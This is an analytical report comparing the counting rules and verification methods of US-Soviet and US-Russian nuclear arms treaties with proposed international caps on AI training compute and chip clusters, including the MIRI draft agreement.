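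The treaty also limited the number of warheads on each missile. Neither side could put more warheads on an existing type of ICBM than it had tested on that type by 1 May 1979. Each side could introduce one new type of ICBM, with at most ten warheads, and no submarine missile could carry more than 14. The United States had tested the Minuteman III with seven warheads but deployed it with no more than three, and it promised to keep to that limit.

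Negotiators needed rules for things that neither side could see. If a country had tested a type of launcher with a MIRVed missile, every launcher of that type counted as MIRVed, whatever it held. A missile that performed the manoeuvre for releasing a warhead during a flight test was treated as having released one, even if it released nothing. The two sides also agreed that all the silos in two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, would count as MIRVed.

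The ceilings did not cover test and training launchers, 177 partly dismantled American silos, or the anti-submarine version of a Soviet heavy bomber. The Soviet Union also kept the Backfire, a bomber whose range the two governments disputed, outside the ceilings and gave a separate assurance that it would not build more than 30 a year.

The limits still allowed a very large number of warheads. A country could have had 820 ICBMs with ten warheads each, 380 submarine missiles with 14 each, and 120 bombers with 20 cruise missiles each. Even if its other 930 missiles and bombers had carried one warhead apiece, the total would have been nearly 17,000. Reaching that figure would have taken many years and a great deal of money, and neither side came close.

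President Carter asked the Senate to delay ratifying SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but both countries honoured its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. That November the United States knowingly exceeded the limit of 1,320 by equipping another B-52 with cruise missiles. The Soviet Union seems never to have made the promised cut to 2,250, since it declared 2,504 launchers and bombers in 1979 and 2,500 in 1990.

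### START I and attributed warheads

START I counted warheads, but its negotiators did not want inspectors to open every missile, so they attributed a fixed number of warheads to each missile type and multiplied it by the number of those missiles a country had deployed. Each SS-18, for example, counted as ten warheads. For a new type, the starting point was the largest number of warheads the country had released, or simulated releasing, in a flight test of that missile.

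The treaty required cuts in three stages, set out in the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty*. The table compares these stages with the holdings each side declared for September 1990.

| | Deployed missiles and bombers | Attributed warheads | Of these, on missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1990 | 2,246 | 10,563 | 8,210 |
| Soviet Union, 1990 | 2,500 | 10,271 | 9,416 |
| Limit after three years | 2,100 | 9,150 | 8,050 |
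| Limit after five years | 1,900 | 7,950 | 6,750 |
| Limit after seven years | 1,600 | 6,000 | 4,900 |

Two further limits restrained almost only the Soviet Union. It had to cut its SS-18s from 308 to 154, which removed 1,540 warheads from the count. Each side also had to keep the combined payload capacity of its missiles, known as throw-weight, below 3,600 tonnes. The Soviet missiles had nearly twice that capacity in 1990, while the American ones were already well below the limit.

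The rules counted fewer warheads on bombers than they could carry, because bombers take hours to reach their targets and are less suited to a surprise attack than missiles. Each of the first 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, although it could carry up to 20. Each of the first 180 such Soviet bombers counted as eight, although it could carry 16. A bomber with only bombs or short-range missiles counted as one.

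A country could also reduce its total by removing warheads from missiles it kept in place. The treaty limited this to 1,250 warheads at any one time, because the country could later put them back. If a country removed more than two warheads per missile, or any number from the Minuteman III, it had to destroy the platform that held them and install a new one.

A ceiling on the number of AI chips would have the same weakness as SALT I's ceiling on launchers, since manufacturers keep making each chip more powerful. Counting in H100-equivalents avoids this problem by measuring computing capacity, much as START I counted warheads.

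START II, signed in 1993, would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles, but it never took effect. The next treaty to take effect was the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 strategic warheads by the end of 2012. Russia had wanted definitions and counting rules like those in START, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control*. The final text was a few hundred words long and had no such rules, so each government decided for itself which warheads to count.

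### New START and the bomber rule

New START, signed in 2010, counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile instead of using START I's attributed numbers. It gave both sides seven years to meet its three ceilings (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *New START Treaty*).

New START kept a nominal warhead count for bombers. Each deployed heavy bomber counted as one warhead, although it could carry 16 to 20, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. When the two presidents signed the treaty, the United States had 44 nuclear-capable B-52s and 16 B-2s, according to New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement*, a critical analysis.

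| Bomber | Number | Most weapons per aircraft | Total capacity | Counted under New START |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-52 | 44 | 20 | 880 | 44 |
| B-2 | 16 | 16 | 256 | 16 |
| Total | 60 | | 1,136 | 60 |

The bombers would have counted as only 60 of the 1,550 deployed warheads the treaty allowed, leaving 1,490 for missiles. A fully loaded force could therefore have had 1,490 missile warheads and 1,136 bomber weapons, a total of 2,626, without breaking the treaty. The United States did not have 1,136 weapons assigned to bombers, so this was more a legal possibility than a realistic one.

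The rule was a compromise between counting the weapons actually aboard bombers and counting each bomber's full load. The first count would usually have been zero, because neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers. The second would have included weapons that the two sides might not own. Kristensen and Oelrich called the compromise a "fake" counting rule that freed up a large pool of warhead spaces. The rule also helps explain how the United States and Russia could each have about 1,700 deployed strategic warheads in early 2026, by the expert estimates in Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), without breaking a limit of 1,550. Analysts usually include the weapons stored at bomber bases, while the treaty counted only the aircraft.

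### Warheads in storage

Those estimates give each country roughly 4,000 warheads, not counting retired ones, so about 2,300 of each country's warheads were not deployed on strategic missiles or bombers. A large share of Russia's 2,300 are intended for shorter-range weapons, while most of the American ones are intended for strategic missiles and bombers.

A Minuteman III now carries one warhead but was designed for three. If the United States restored two warheads to each of 200 of its 400 deployed Minutemen, it would add 400 warheads. A Trident II submarine missile can carry eight warheads, and analysts believe that it carries four or five on average. Fully loading about 240 Tridents would add roughly another 800. Technicians could arm bombers within days or weeks, but they would need months for the submarines, which have to return to port, and probably years for the missiles in silos.

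SALT II applied to launchers and bombers in storage. It also banned keeping spare ICBMs at launch sites and developing systems to reload silos quickly. New START had a similar ban on rapid reloading. These rules made stored missiles less useful in a war but did not limit stored warheads.

One reason is that warheads are much harder to count than launchers. A satellite can photograph a silo or a submarine under construction, but a warhead is about the size of a person and can sit in any guarded bunker. To count warheads, inspectors would have to enter some of each country's most secret sites and confirm that an object was a real warhead without learning how it worked.

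Both militaries also wanted to keep warheads in reserve. If American inspectors found a serious fault in one type of warhead, the military could replace it with another type from storage. The reserve mattered more after 1992 because the laboratories could no longer develop and test a replacement. It also let the United States expand its forces if relations with Russia got worse.

Governments have twice considered going further. In 1997 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed that their next treaty should include the destruction of warheads, but they never negotiated it. In October 2020 Russia offered to freeze its total number of warheads for a year if the United States did the same and extended New START. The Trump administration wanted the freeze verified, Russia did not agree, and the freeze never took effect.

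### Did the ceilings reduce the arsenals?

A ceiling restrains a country only if the country would otherwise have gone above it. Supporters of the treaties point to the large fall in deployed weapons since 1990. Sceptics reply that governments chose ceilings that suited their existing plans, and that arsenals fell because the Cold War ended. The sceptics are largely right about SALT I and the Moscow Treaty. Their case is weaker for START I, and New START clearly forced some American cuts.

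American officials came close to conceding that SALT I's limit on silos did not change either side's building plans. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American notes on the agreement, acknowledged that the United States had no plans for more land-based launchers and that the Soviet Union might not have intended to build more either. The notes claimed only that the Soviets could not build more for five years without breaking the agreement. This admission is fairly strong evidence because the notes were written to defend SALT I.

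Submarines are a better example of restraint. According to the same notes, the Soviet Union was building eight or nine submarines a year, each with 12 to 16 tubes, which would have filled the 210 extra places in about two years. The Soviet Union reached its limit of 950 tubes and then removed tubes from older submarines as new ones entered service. Some of those older submarines would have been retired anyway, but probably not so soon.

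SALT II's limit on warheads per missile may also have restrained the Soviet Union. The SS-18 was powerful enough to carry well over ten small warheads, but the Soviet Union still declared ten per missile in 1990, four years after the United States abandoned the treaty. Soviet planners may have preferred fewer and larger warheads, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

The dates of START I support both sides. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on ceilings of 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads at Reykjavik in October 1986, when almost nobody expected the Soviet Union to collapse, so the ceilings did not record a decline that had already begun. But arsenals fell sharply before the treaty came into force in December 1994. The American stockpile dropped from about 19,000 warheads in 1991 to about 11,000 in 1994, according to figures the government later declassified. Much of this reduction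 came from President George H. W. Bush's decision in September 1991 to withdraw most short-range nuclear weapons, which no treaty limited. Gorbachev responded with similar promises.

The end of the Cold War explains most of the fall in the total stockpile. START I had more effect on strategic launchers, because it required both sides to destroy silos, submarine tubes and bombers by fixed dates. Even without the treaty, Russia could not have afforded to keep all the forces it inherited from the Soviet Union, but the treaty made the cuts harder to reverse.

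The Moscow Treaty is the clearest case of an agreement that recorded existing plans. President George W. Bush had announced in November 2001 that the United States would reduce its warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 whether or not Russia signed an agreement.

Governments and critics described New START's effect very differently. The White House presented its limit of 1,550 warheads as a cut of 30 per cent from the Moscow Treaty's 2,200. New Paradigms Forum put the cut at less than nine per cent, which is what one gets by starting from 1,700, the bottom of the same range. The numbers that each side declared are more useful:

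| | Ceiling | US, 2011 | US, 2018 | Russia, 2011 | Russia, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,800 | 1,350 | 1,537 | 1,444 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 882 | 652 | 521 | 527 |
| All launchers and bombers | 800 | 1,124 | 800 | 865 | 779 |

Both countries met the deadline of 5 February 2018, according to a congressional report posted by the Federation of American Scientists. Russia was already below the first two ceilings when the treaty began and needed only a small cut to meet the third. The United States had to make cuts to meet all three, and it finished at exactly 800 launchers and bombers. To get there, it disabled four tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines.

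Pentagon planners had helped choose these limits, so the United States was not giving up forces it thought essential. Still, without a treaty it would probably have kept the submarine missile tubes. Congress's 2025 tax and spending law provided $62 million to convert tubes back to carry missiles, but barred the Pentagon from committing the money before March 2026, the month after New START was due to expire.

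### New START's expiry and the talks since

New START had partly stopped working long before it ended. On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Russia also stopped exchanging data. Both governments said they would continue to observe the numerical limits, but each now had to rely mainly on its own intelligence to check the other's compliance.

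The treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the two governments had used in 2021. Putin offered to observe the limits for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did too, but Trump did not take up the offer. His under secretary for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, told the Conference on Disarmament that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was no longer appropriate, according to Fox News. He pointed to China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range weapons. China, with just over 600 warheads, refused to join talks, and Russian officials wanted any wider agreement to include Britain and France.

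American and Russian negotiators discussed the treaty in Abu Dhabi as it expired. The Kremlin said both sides saw the need for talks as soon as possible, but its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, dismissed a reported plan to observe the limits informally for six months. The two countries agreed to restore high-level military contacts. Peskov was still calling arms talks "long overdue" in late September, according to The News International's *Are Russia-US arms talks heading for a restart?* (2026).

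Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks at Shenzhen on 19 November, but without any steps towards limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But Xi's own statement left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts. Trump told Fox News that China had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons in return for a halt to its own expansion, and that this would be hard for him. Later that month, the Kremlin aide Yuri Ushakov said that no three-way consultations had been scheduled yet, the Russian news site Life.ru reported.

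In December 2026 no treaty limited the strategic forces of the United States or Russia, and none was being negotiated, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The two countries still observe some older agreements that reduce the risk of accidental war, including one on advance notice of missile launches. The association wants the five long-established nuclear powers to freeze the size of their forces and pledge not to add warheads to existing missiles and bombers. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* raises the possibility that China, Russia and the United States could voluntarily keep to New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China could probably accept that limit because it is unlikely to reach it even with a missile in every launcher, so the limit would do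 little to restrain China's present expansion.

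## How can compliance with each kind of limit be checked?

Seismic stations around the world can detect any underground nuclear explosion as large as 150 kilotons, so neither superpower could have hidden a test near the TTBT's limit. They could still disagree about a test's size. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations for most of the 1980s, mainly because American analysts had not fully corrected for a difference in the rock beneath the two countries' test sites.

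### Estimating yield from seismic waves

An underground explosion sends pressure waves, called P waves, through the Earth's interior. Seismologists measure the largest ground movement in the first few seconds of the signal and convert it to a magnitude. The scale is logarithmic, so ten times as much movement adds one unit. They average the results from many stations and then estimate the yield with a formula fitted to explosions of known size:

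m = a + b log Y

Here m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b are constants that depend on the test site. *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) quotes published values for the main Soviet and American sites.

| Test site | a | b | Magnitude of a 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semipalatinsk | 4.45 | 0.75 | 6.08 |
| Nevada | 3.92 | 0.81 | 5.68 |

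The same explosion registers about 0.4 magnitude units higher in Kazakhstan than in Nevada. Evernden and Marsh (1987) attribute the difference to variations in the Earth's crust and upper mantle. The mantle under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the seismic signal.

An analyst who uses the American formula for a Soviet test without correcting for this bias will overestimate the yield by a factor of:

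10^(bias / b)

With b at 0.75, a bias of only 0.3 magnitude units overstates the yield by a factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.5, so a lawful Soviet test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 375 kilotons.

American scientists knew by the mid-1960s that the formula used to estimate yields in Nevada could overestimate them where the rock carries seismic waves well. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device called Longshot on an Alaskan island with such rock, and the Nevada formula put its yield at 300 kilotons.

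Officials seem to have made a similar error when choosing the threshold. In 1974 Lodal and Sonnenfeldt equated a magnitude of 5.75 at Semipalatinsk with about 140 kilotons, but the later Soviet formula gives only 54. Not all agencies measured magnitude the same way, which may account for some of the gap.

### The charges of Soviet cheating

The Air Force centre that monitors foreign tests began reporting Soviet explosions well above 150 kilotons soon after the limit took effect in 1976. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific reviewers agreed unanimously that it needed to lower its yield estimates to correct for bias. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts that they recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, because they wanted to be fairly sure of never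 underestimating a Soviet test.

Correcting for only half of the bias still leaves a large error. If the true bias is 0.3 units and analysts subtract 0.15, they overestimate yields by a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.6, so a lawful 150-kiloton test looks like a test of about 240 kilotons.

The estimates also had a random error, which officials described as a "factor of two". For a test of exactly 150 kilotons, 95 per cent of estimates should fall between 75 and 300. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons could therefore have been as large as 300. That was possible, but a Soviet planner could not have relied on it, because a 300-kiloton test had only about one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or less, and the same chance of being measured above 600. If the errors were independent, the chance that three such tests would all be measured within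 the limit was about one in 64,000.

The Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted this uncertainty, reasoning that monitors would notice a sustained programme of large tests and that an occasional test slightly over the limit would bring little military benefit. The Reagan administration and conservative analysts outside it took a harder view. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the violations as fact and used them to argue against signing agreements without "ironclad" verification. The director of the government's arms control agency repeated the charge in June 1988, although a series of technical reviews had found no basis for it. In 1990 the Bush administration replaced "likely violation" with a vaguer statement about what "past evidence suggested".

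Van der Vink and Paine are not neutral, since Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that supported a complete test ban. But the data support their argument. After correction for the best estimate of the bias, a few Soviet tests still appear to exceed 150 kilotons, though all of them lie within the scatter expected from tests that obeyed the limit. This does not rule out small violations. American officials also had other reasons for suspicion. Arms Control Wonk's *Joint Verification Experiments* points out that the Soviet Union broke other agreements by building a forbidden radar at Krasnoyarsk and continuing to develop biological weapons.

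### The 1988 experiment and the 1990 protocol

The simplest way to remove the bias was to record explosions of known size at the Soviet site. The original treaty required the two sides to exchange such data, but only after ratification, and they did not exchange any until June 1988.

Private scientists moved faster. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the Semipalatinsk site. Soviet engineers set off chemical explosions of known size nearby to calibrate the instruments. One station clearly recorded a 10-ton explosion from 255 kilometres away, according to the Office of Technology Assessment.

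The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields at the test site instead, using a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the nuclear device and lower an electrical cable into it. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments record how fast the cable shortens. Analysts calculate the yield from this speed and the properties of the rock. Officials expected an uncertainty factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons in familiar types of rock. But an error of one metre in the distance between the cable and the explosion could change the estimate for a 150-kiloton test by about 50 kilotons.

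In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, in Nevada on 17 August and at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. In Nevada, the American CORRTEX method gave yields of 155 and 163 kilotons, apparently above the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. The American readings were still within the method's stated error for a lawful test. Because even good instruments have some error, a lawful test close to a limit will sometimes appear to exceed it.

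Seismologists could also reduce the random error by combining several kinds of seismic wave. If each method has an uncertainty factor K and the errors are independent, Z methods together have a factor of:

F = K^(1/√Z)

Combining two methods with independent errors, each uncertain by a factor of 2, reduces the uncertainty in the yield estimate to a factor of 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. Combining methods does not remove a bias they share, so calibration is still necessary. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismic stations. In 1989, a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. For four of them, yields estimated from seismic readings in Norway were within a factor of 1.3 of the published figures, which supports the agency's conclusion, though the sample is small.

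CORRTEX cannot detect a secret test, because engineers have to install it beforehand. Frank Gaffney, a former senior Pentagon official, wrote in 1988 that some of his former colleagues saw this as an advantage, since time spent on CORRTEX delayed a complete ban. His account is more credible than the same charge from a test-ban campaigner because he was describing his own side.

The 1990 protocol allowed both methods for tests above its 50-kiloton threshold and required both sides to share geological data about their test sites, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017). The Senate then approved the treaty 98 to 0. The Soviet Union had held its last test before the protocol took effect, so the Americans never used their new rights to measure a Soviet weapon.

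### Counting launchers and warheads

The SALT agreements relied on national technical means, a state's own remote monitoring. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and not to hide its forces from them. Ships, aircraft and ground stations also tracked missile tests and picked up the radio signals that a missile sends back to its engineers. Analysts used these signals to estimate the missile's size and the number of warheads it released. SALT II banned encrypting these signals if doing so would make compliance harder to check.

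START I limited warheads as well as launchers, so the two sides needed information that satellites could not provide. They exchanged lists of their missiles and bombers, notified each other when they moved or destroyed any, and let inspectors compare the lists with what they found at the bases. Each side also stationed monitors at the gates of a missile factory in the other country.

Under New START, each side could make 18 inspections a year, up to ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. When inspectors arrived at one of these bases, the host declared how many warheads each missile there carried. The inspectors chose one missile, and technicians opened its front end, with covers over the warheads to hide their design. The inspectors then counted the covered objects. If the host said one of them was not a warhead, the inspectors could check it for radiation.

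Inspectors could look at only a small share of the missiles, but the host did not know in advance which ones they would choose. Suppose that a country has hidden extra warheads on one missile in five. The chance that ten random choices all miss them is:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

The two sides carried out 328 inspections before inspections stopped in 2020. The State Department later told Congress that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit at times in 2024, but that the department could not be sure.

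These inspections worked because each warhead was attached to a missile at a declared place. Warheads kept elsewhere would need a different method, such as detecting their radiation. In July 1989 NRDC and Soviet scientists tested radiation detection on a nuclear warhead aboard the *Slava*, a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea. The US government had declined to take part in such an experiment, and a State Department official had argued in 1988 that shielding could hide the warheads and that radiation from ships' reactors would confuse the detectors. Both objections matter most when the warhead's owner does not cooperate.

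### Explosions near zero yield

Under a 150-kiloton limit, the hard part of monitoring is measuring the yield. Under a zero-yield treaty, monitors have to detect a much weaker signal and then work out whether a nuclear explosion caused it. Detection is often the easier task. In 1985, a seismic array in Norway recorded a quarter-kiloton Soviet test from 3,800 kilometres away, with a signal about 30 times as strong as the background noise. But thousands of small earthquakes and mining explosions produce signals of similar size.

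A state can also muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. The cavity spreads the pressure over a wide area of rock, so less of the energy turns into seismic waves. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that full decoupling could make low-frequency waves about 70 times weaker, but high-frequency waves only about seven to ten times weaker. High-frequency waves fade over long distances, so stations near a test site are particularly useful for detecting decoupled tests. The agency thought nobody could secretly build a cavity large enough to decouple a 10-kiloton explosion.

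The test-ban organisation's monitoring network can detect unmuffled explosions of about 100 tons, according to the Arms Control Association. The German institute SWP puts the threshold for reliable detection at 500 to 1,000 tons.

#### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

The American accusation against China concerns an event well below either figure. On 22 June 2020, a station in Kazakhstan recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor from Lop Nur, China's test site, about 450 miles away. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) attributes these details to Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state, who said the signal did not fit an earthquake or a mining explosion.

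In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, said that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests and had prepared for some with yields in the hundreds of tons. In 2019 the State Department had said only that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" in 2018. DiNanno's statement was the first direct American charge that China had broken its obligations under the CTBT, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. China denies the accusation.

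A magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tons by the Semipalatinsk formula and about 36 tons by the Nevada formula. Both formulas are based mostly on data from much larger explosions, so they give only rough estimates at this size. The State Department's estimate is 10 tons, assuming the explosion was not muffled.

In SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), Philipp Rombach notes that the station recorded two signals 12 seconds apart. The second could have come from the roof of a cavity collapsing after a decoupled explosion. Decoupling can reduce the apparent yield by a factor of at least 20 to 40, so the real yield would have been at least 200 to 400 tons. Rombach thinks that is too large for a permitted experiment with chemical explosives, and unusually large for a test of whether a warhead is safe in an accident. He calls the evidence inconclusive, but urges Germany to take the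 accusation seriously because China has offered no convincing alternative explanation.

Rombach's argument depends on the assumption that the explosion was decoupled. If it was not, a chemical explosion of roughly 10 tons, which the treaty permits, could have produced a signal of similar strength. The double signal makes a cavity collapse more plausible but does not prove it. The test-ban organisation said its data were insufficient to support the American claim, according to the National Herald's *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020*. The United States may have better evidence that it has not published.

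The zero-yield standard forbids explosions that involve a self-sustaining chain reaction, but seismic waves alone cannot show whether a very small explosion involved one. An inspection might settle a dispute over such an explosion by finding radioactive traces or a collapsed cavity, but the CTBT provides for inspections only once it is in force. The Biden administration invited observers from the other four long-established nuclear powers to the Nevada site, and China and Russia declined.

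The tunnel experiment in Nevada on 30 September 2026 was partly a response to this problem. According to the NNSA, it focused on detecting decoupled explosions. Scientists set off chemical explosives together with radioactive tracers and recorded ground movement, low-frequency sound, electromagnetic signals and gases. They will use the data to improve models that distinguish between kinds of underground explosions. The results may help interpret the 2020 signal, but they cannot make up for the lack of measurements near Lop Nur at the time.

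### Finding AI chips

A large data centre is easier to find than a stored warhead. It needs a big electricity supply and cooling equipment, and both show up in satellite photographs. Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, already combines these photographs with planning documents to estimate the power of individual sites.

The difficulty of checking compliance depends on scale. The table assumes that each H100-equivalent needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, and achieves 40 per cent of its peak speed. The last column shows how long a run of 10^24 FLOP would take, which is the cap proposed by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

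| H100-equivalents | Power | What an outside observer might see | Time for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | Nothing unusual | 5 years |
| 320 | 450 kilowatts | An ordinary commercial building | 3 months |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | A building with a large cooling plant | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | A large site with its own substation | 7 hours |

Satellites are well suited to finding the largest sites, but not every cluster that could break a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could visit the monitored facilities, but intelligence agencies would have to look for undeclared clusters. They would be much more likely to find a cluster of 10,000 chips than one of a few hundred.

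Power use also gives only a rough estimate of the number of H100-equivalents in a building. Nvidia's newer B200 chip performs about 1.6 times as many operations per watt as the H100, so two sites with the same electricity supply can differ by that much in computing capacity. Checking an aggregate cap would require inspectors or sales records to establish which chips each site has, much as START needed inspectors to count the warheads inside a silo.

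Sales records are an advantage because a handful of companies make nearly all advanced AI chips. Governments could start from the number produced and ask each owner to account for its share, though they would have to deal with chips already sold and with smuggling. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. That wide range shows how incomplete present records are. However, a hidden chip is less useful than a hidden warhead, because its owner must power it and connect it to many others before it can help train a large model.

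### Measuring a training run

A training run produces no signal comparable to the seismic wave from a nuclear test. Someone watching a data centre from outside might estimate how much electricity it uses, but could not tell whether its chips are training one large model, training many small ones or answering users' questions. To check compliance with a per-run cap, inspectors therefore have to find out both whether a run took place and how large it was, as they do with nuclear tests.

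A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, working at 40 per cent of peak for 90 days, performs about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. This is enough for one run at 310 times the proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP, or for 310 separate runs at the cap. If the operator accounts for 99 per cent of the work, the unexplained 1 per cent is still enough for a forbidden run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors would have to account for about 99.7 per cent of the work to rule out a hidden run above the cap. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would be easier to check, because they would need to account for only about two-thirds of the work.

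An operator could also divide work between sites or describe training as something else. When computing is rented, inspectors have to establish who is behind each customer account, a problem nobody has solved.

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes one way to check training runs. Chips would occasionally save a coded record of the model's parameters. The developer would keep enough information to show how training had produced those parameters, and inspectors could repeat small parts of the calculation to test that account. If 1 per cent of the record were false, 300 random checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding a false part. This works only if inspectors know where the chips are, so the plan also includes tracking them from the factory.

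Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), an early comparison with nuclear treaties, concluded that with substantial preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of checking AI agreements could be reduced to a level that governments had managed in nuclear arms control. To prepare, researchers would have to develop secure, affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing commercial secrets, and governments would have to build a partial monitoring system that they could expand quickly.

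*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) goes into more detail and describes six largely independent verification methods. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, such as protected whistleblowers. To cheat, a state would have to defeat several of these methods at once. The report covers AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips, so its conclusions are less reassuring for a cap that a state could exceed with a few hundred.

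Some of the components are beginning to appear. Nvidia has developed optional software that can estimate a chip's location from how long messages take to reach the company's servers. But a chip's location does not reveal what it is calculating, and a government could not rely on software that the owner may choose not to install. Baker and his colleagues acknowledge that many of the technologies they describe have yet to be built or tested against determined attempts to defeat them. Seismologists could put the uncertainty in their yield estimates at a factor of 1.3 because they had compared the estimates with explosions of known size. Rival governments have not yet run a comparable trial with training runs of known size, so there is no equivalent figure for how accurately inspectors could measure a training run.

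## What do AI cap proposals take from the nuclear treaties?

The MIRI draft agreement of November 2025 is the most detailed proposal to cap AI training. It cites the TTBT as a precedent for limiting the size of training runs, and START for setting limits below present levels and making each side declare its equipment. Scher and colleagues claim only that such precedents show governments can carry out such measures, and they accept that a rule that worked for weapons might not work for AI.

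### The MIRI draft

The ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would have stopped some well-known models, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024 that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. Governments could not stop people from using downloaded copies, so the draft allows existing models to stay in use. It sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training (further training of a finished model, for example to make it better at programming).

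A developer who wants to do a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must hand over the training code and an estimate of the run's size, and give officials supervised access to the data. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be present at the facility and approve the run in writing before it starts. The developer can use only techniques on an approved list, and officials can ask for copies of the unfinished model or order a pause. Smaller runs need no permission. The draft also allows exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

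MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run at the 10^24 limit would cost around a million dollars. At the same price per operation, a run at the bottom of the approval tier would cost about $10,000, so two rival governments would have to inspect some very small projects. The website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a variant of the draft that is easier on developers, because a run can go ahead if officials do not respond within 30 days. It also puts a new international agency with a 15-seat council in charge, whereas the MIRI draft starts with a council of two, the United States and China, each with a veto.

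The hardware rules would apply to any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, register them and gather them into declared facilities, though private owners could keep owning them and use them remotely. Owners could not move chips without two weeks' notice and official approval. A broken chip would still count until inspectors had certified its destruction. The draft also limits the total memory of an unmonitored cluster, to make it harder to train a large model across many small clusters.

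Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because of how long such a cluster would need for a forbidden run. They assume that it calculates with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and achieves half its peak speed. The two factors cancel out, so the cluster works at the full 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second per chip:

16 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second

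10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

A run of 10^24 FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or two years. At 16-bit precision and 40 per cent of peak performance, it takes five years. Even on the faster assumptions, few developers would wait two years for a model that others could have trained before the agreement.

Any limit on FLOP needs a rule for counting operations at different precisions. The draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation, although it does less work than a 16-bit one, so a developer cannot fit a larger model under the cap by using lower precision.

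### How the draft reads the TTBT

Scher and colleagues write that the TTBT's purpose and effect were to "at least somewhat hinder" the development of larger and more destructive warheads. That describes the effect fairly, although the United States had little need for larger warheads by then.

That account of the purpose is more generous than the American records support. Kissinger wanted a threshold that would let the laboratories continue to test vigorously, and he got one. By contrast, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would stop the leading AI companies from training any new flagship model. The TTBT shows that rivals can agree on a numerical limit, but the limit they chose allowed most of their work to continue.

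According to the draft's commentary, numerical limits also prevent disputes that vaguer language would cause. The 150-kiloton figure made the limit clear, but American officials then spent more than a decade accusing the Soviet Union of exceeding it. Governments would probably have similar disputes over measurement under a FLOP limit.

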